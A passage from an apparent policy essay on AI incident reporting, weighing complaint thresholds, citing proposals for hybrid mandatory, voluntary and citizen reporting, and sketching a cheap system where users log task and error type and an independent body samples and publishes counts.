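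Low thresholds would not reliably have that effect, though. A raw count of complaints is mediocre public evidence, which can make herding worse. Competitors could also inflate the count.

Some proposals avoid choosing a single threshold. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with an agency to investigate incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that researchers generally support incident reporting but propose systems with conflicting designs and aims. Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because preventing disasters requires a few thorough investigations, while helping a firm choose an AI assistant requires many small reports that nobody investigates individually.

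It would be enough to count most small reports and investigate very few. The accountant would pick a task and a type of error from a short list, such as "financial summary, wrong figure", and the tool would add the model version. She wouldn't have to send the accounts or prove anything. Duplicate reports wasted the time of software maintainers, who need to hear of a flaw only once, but here they would be useful, because fifty reports of the same error suggest that it is common. An independent body could check a sample to see how many reports were genuine, then publish the counts and look closely only at errors that kept recurring. It would also depend on the developers to tell it how often people had used each tool for each task.
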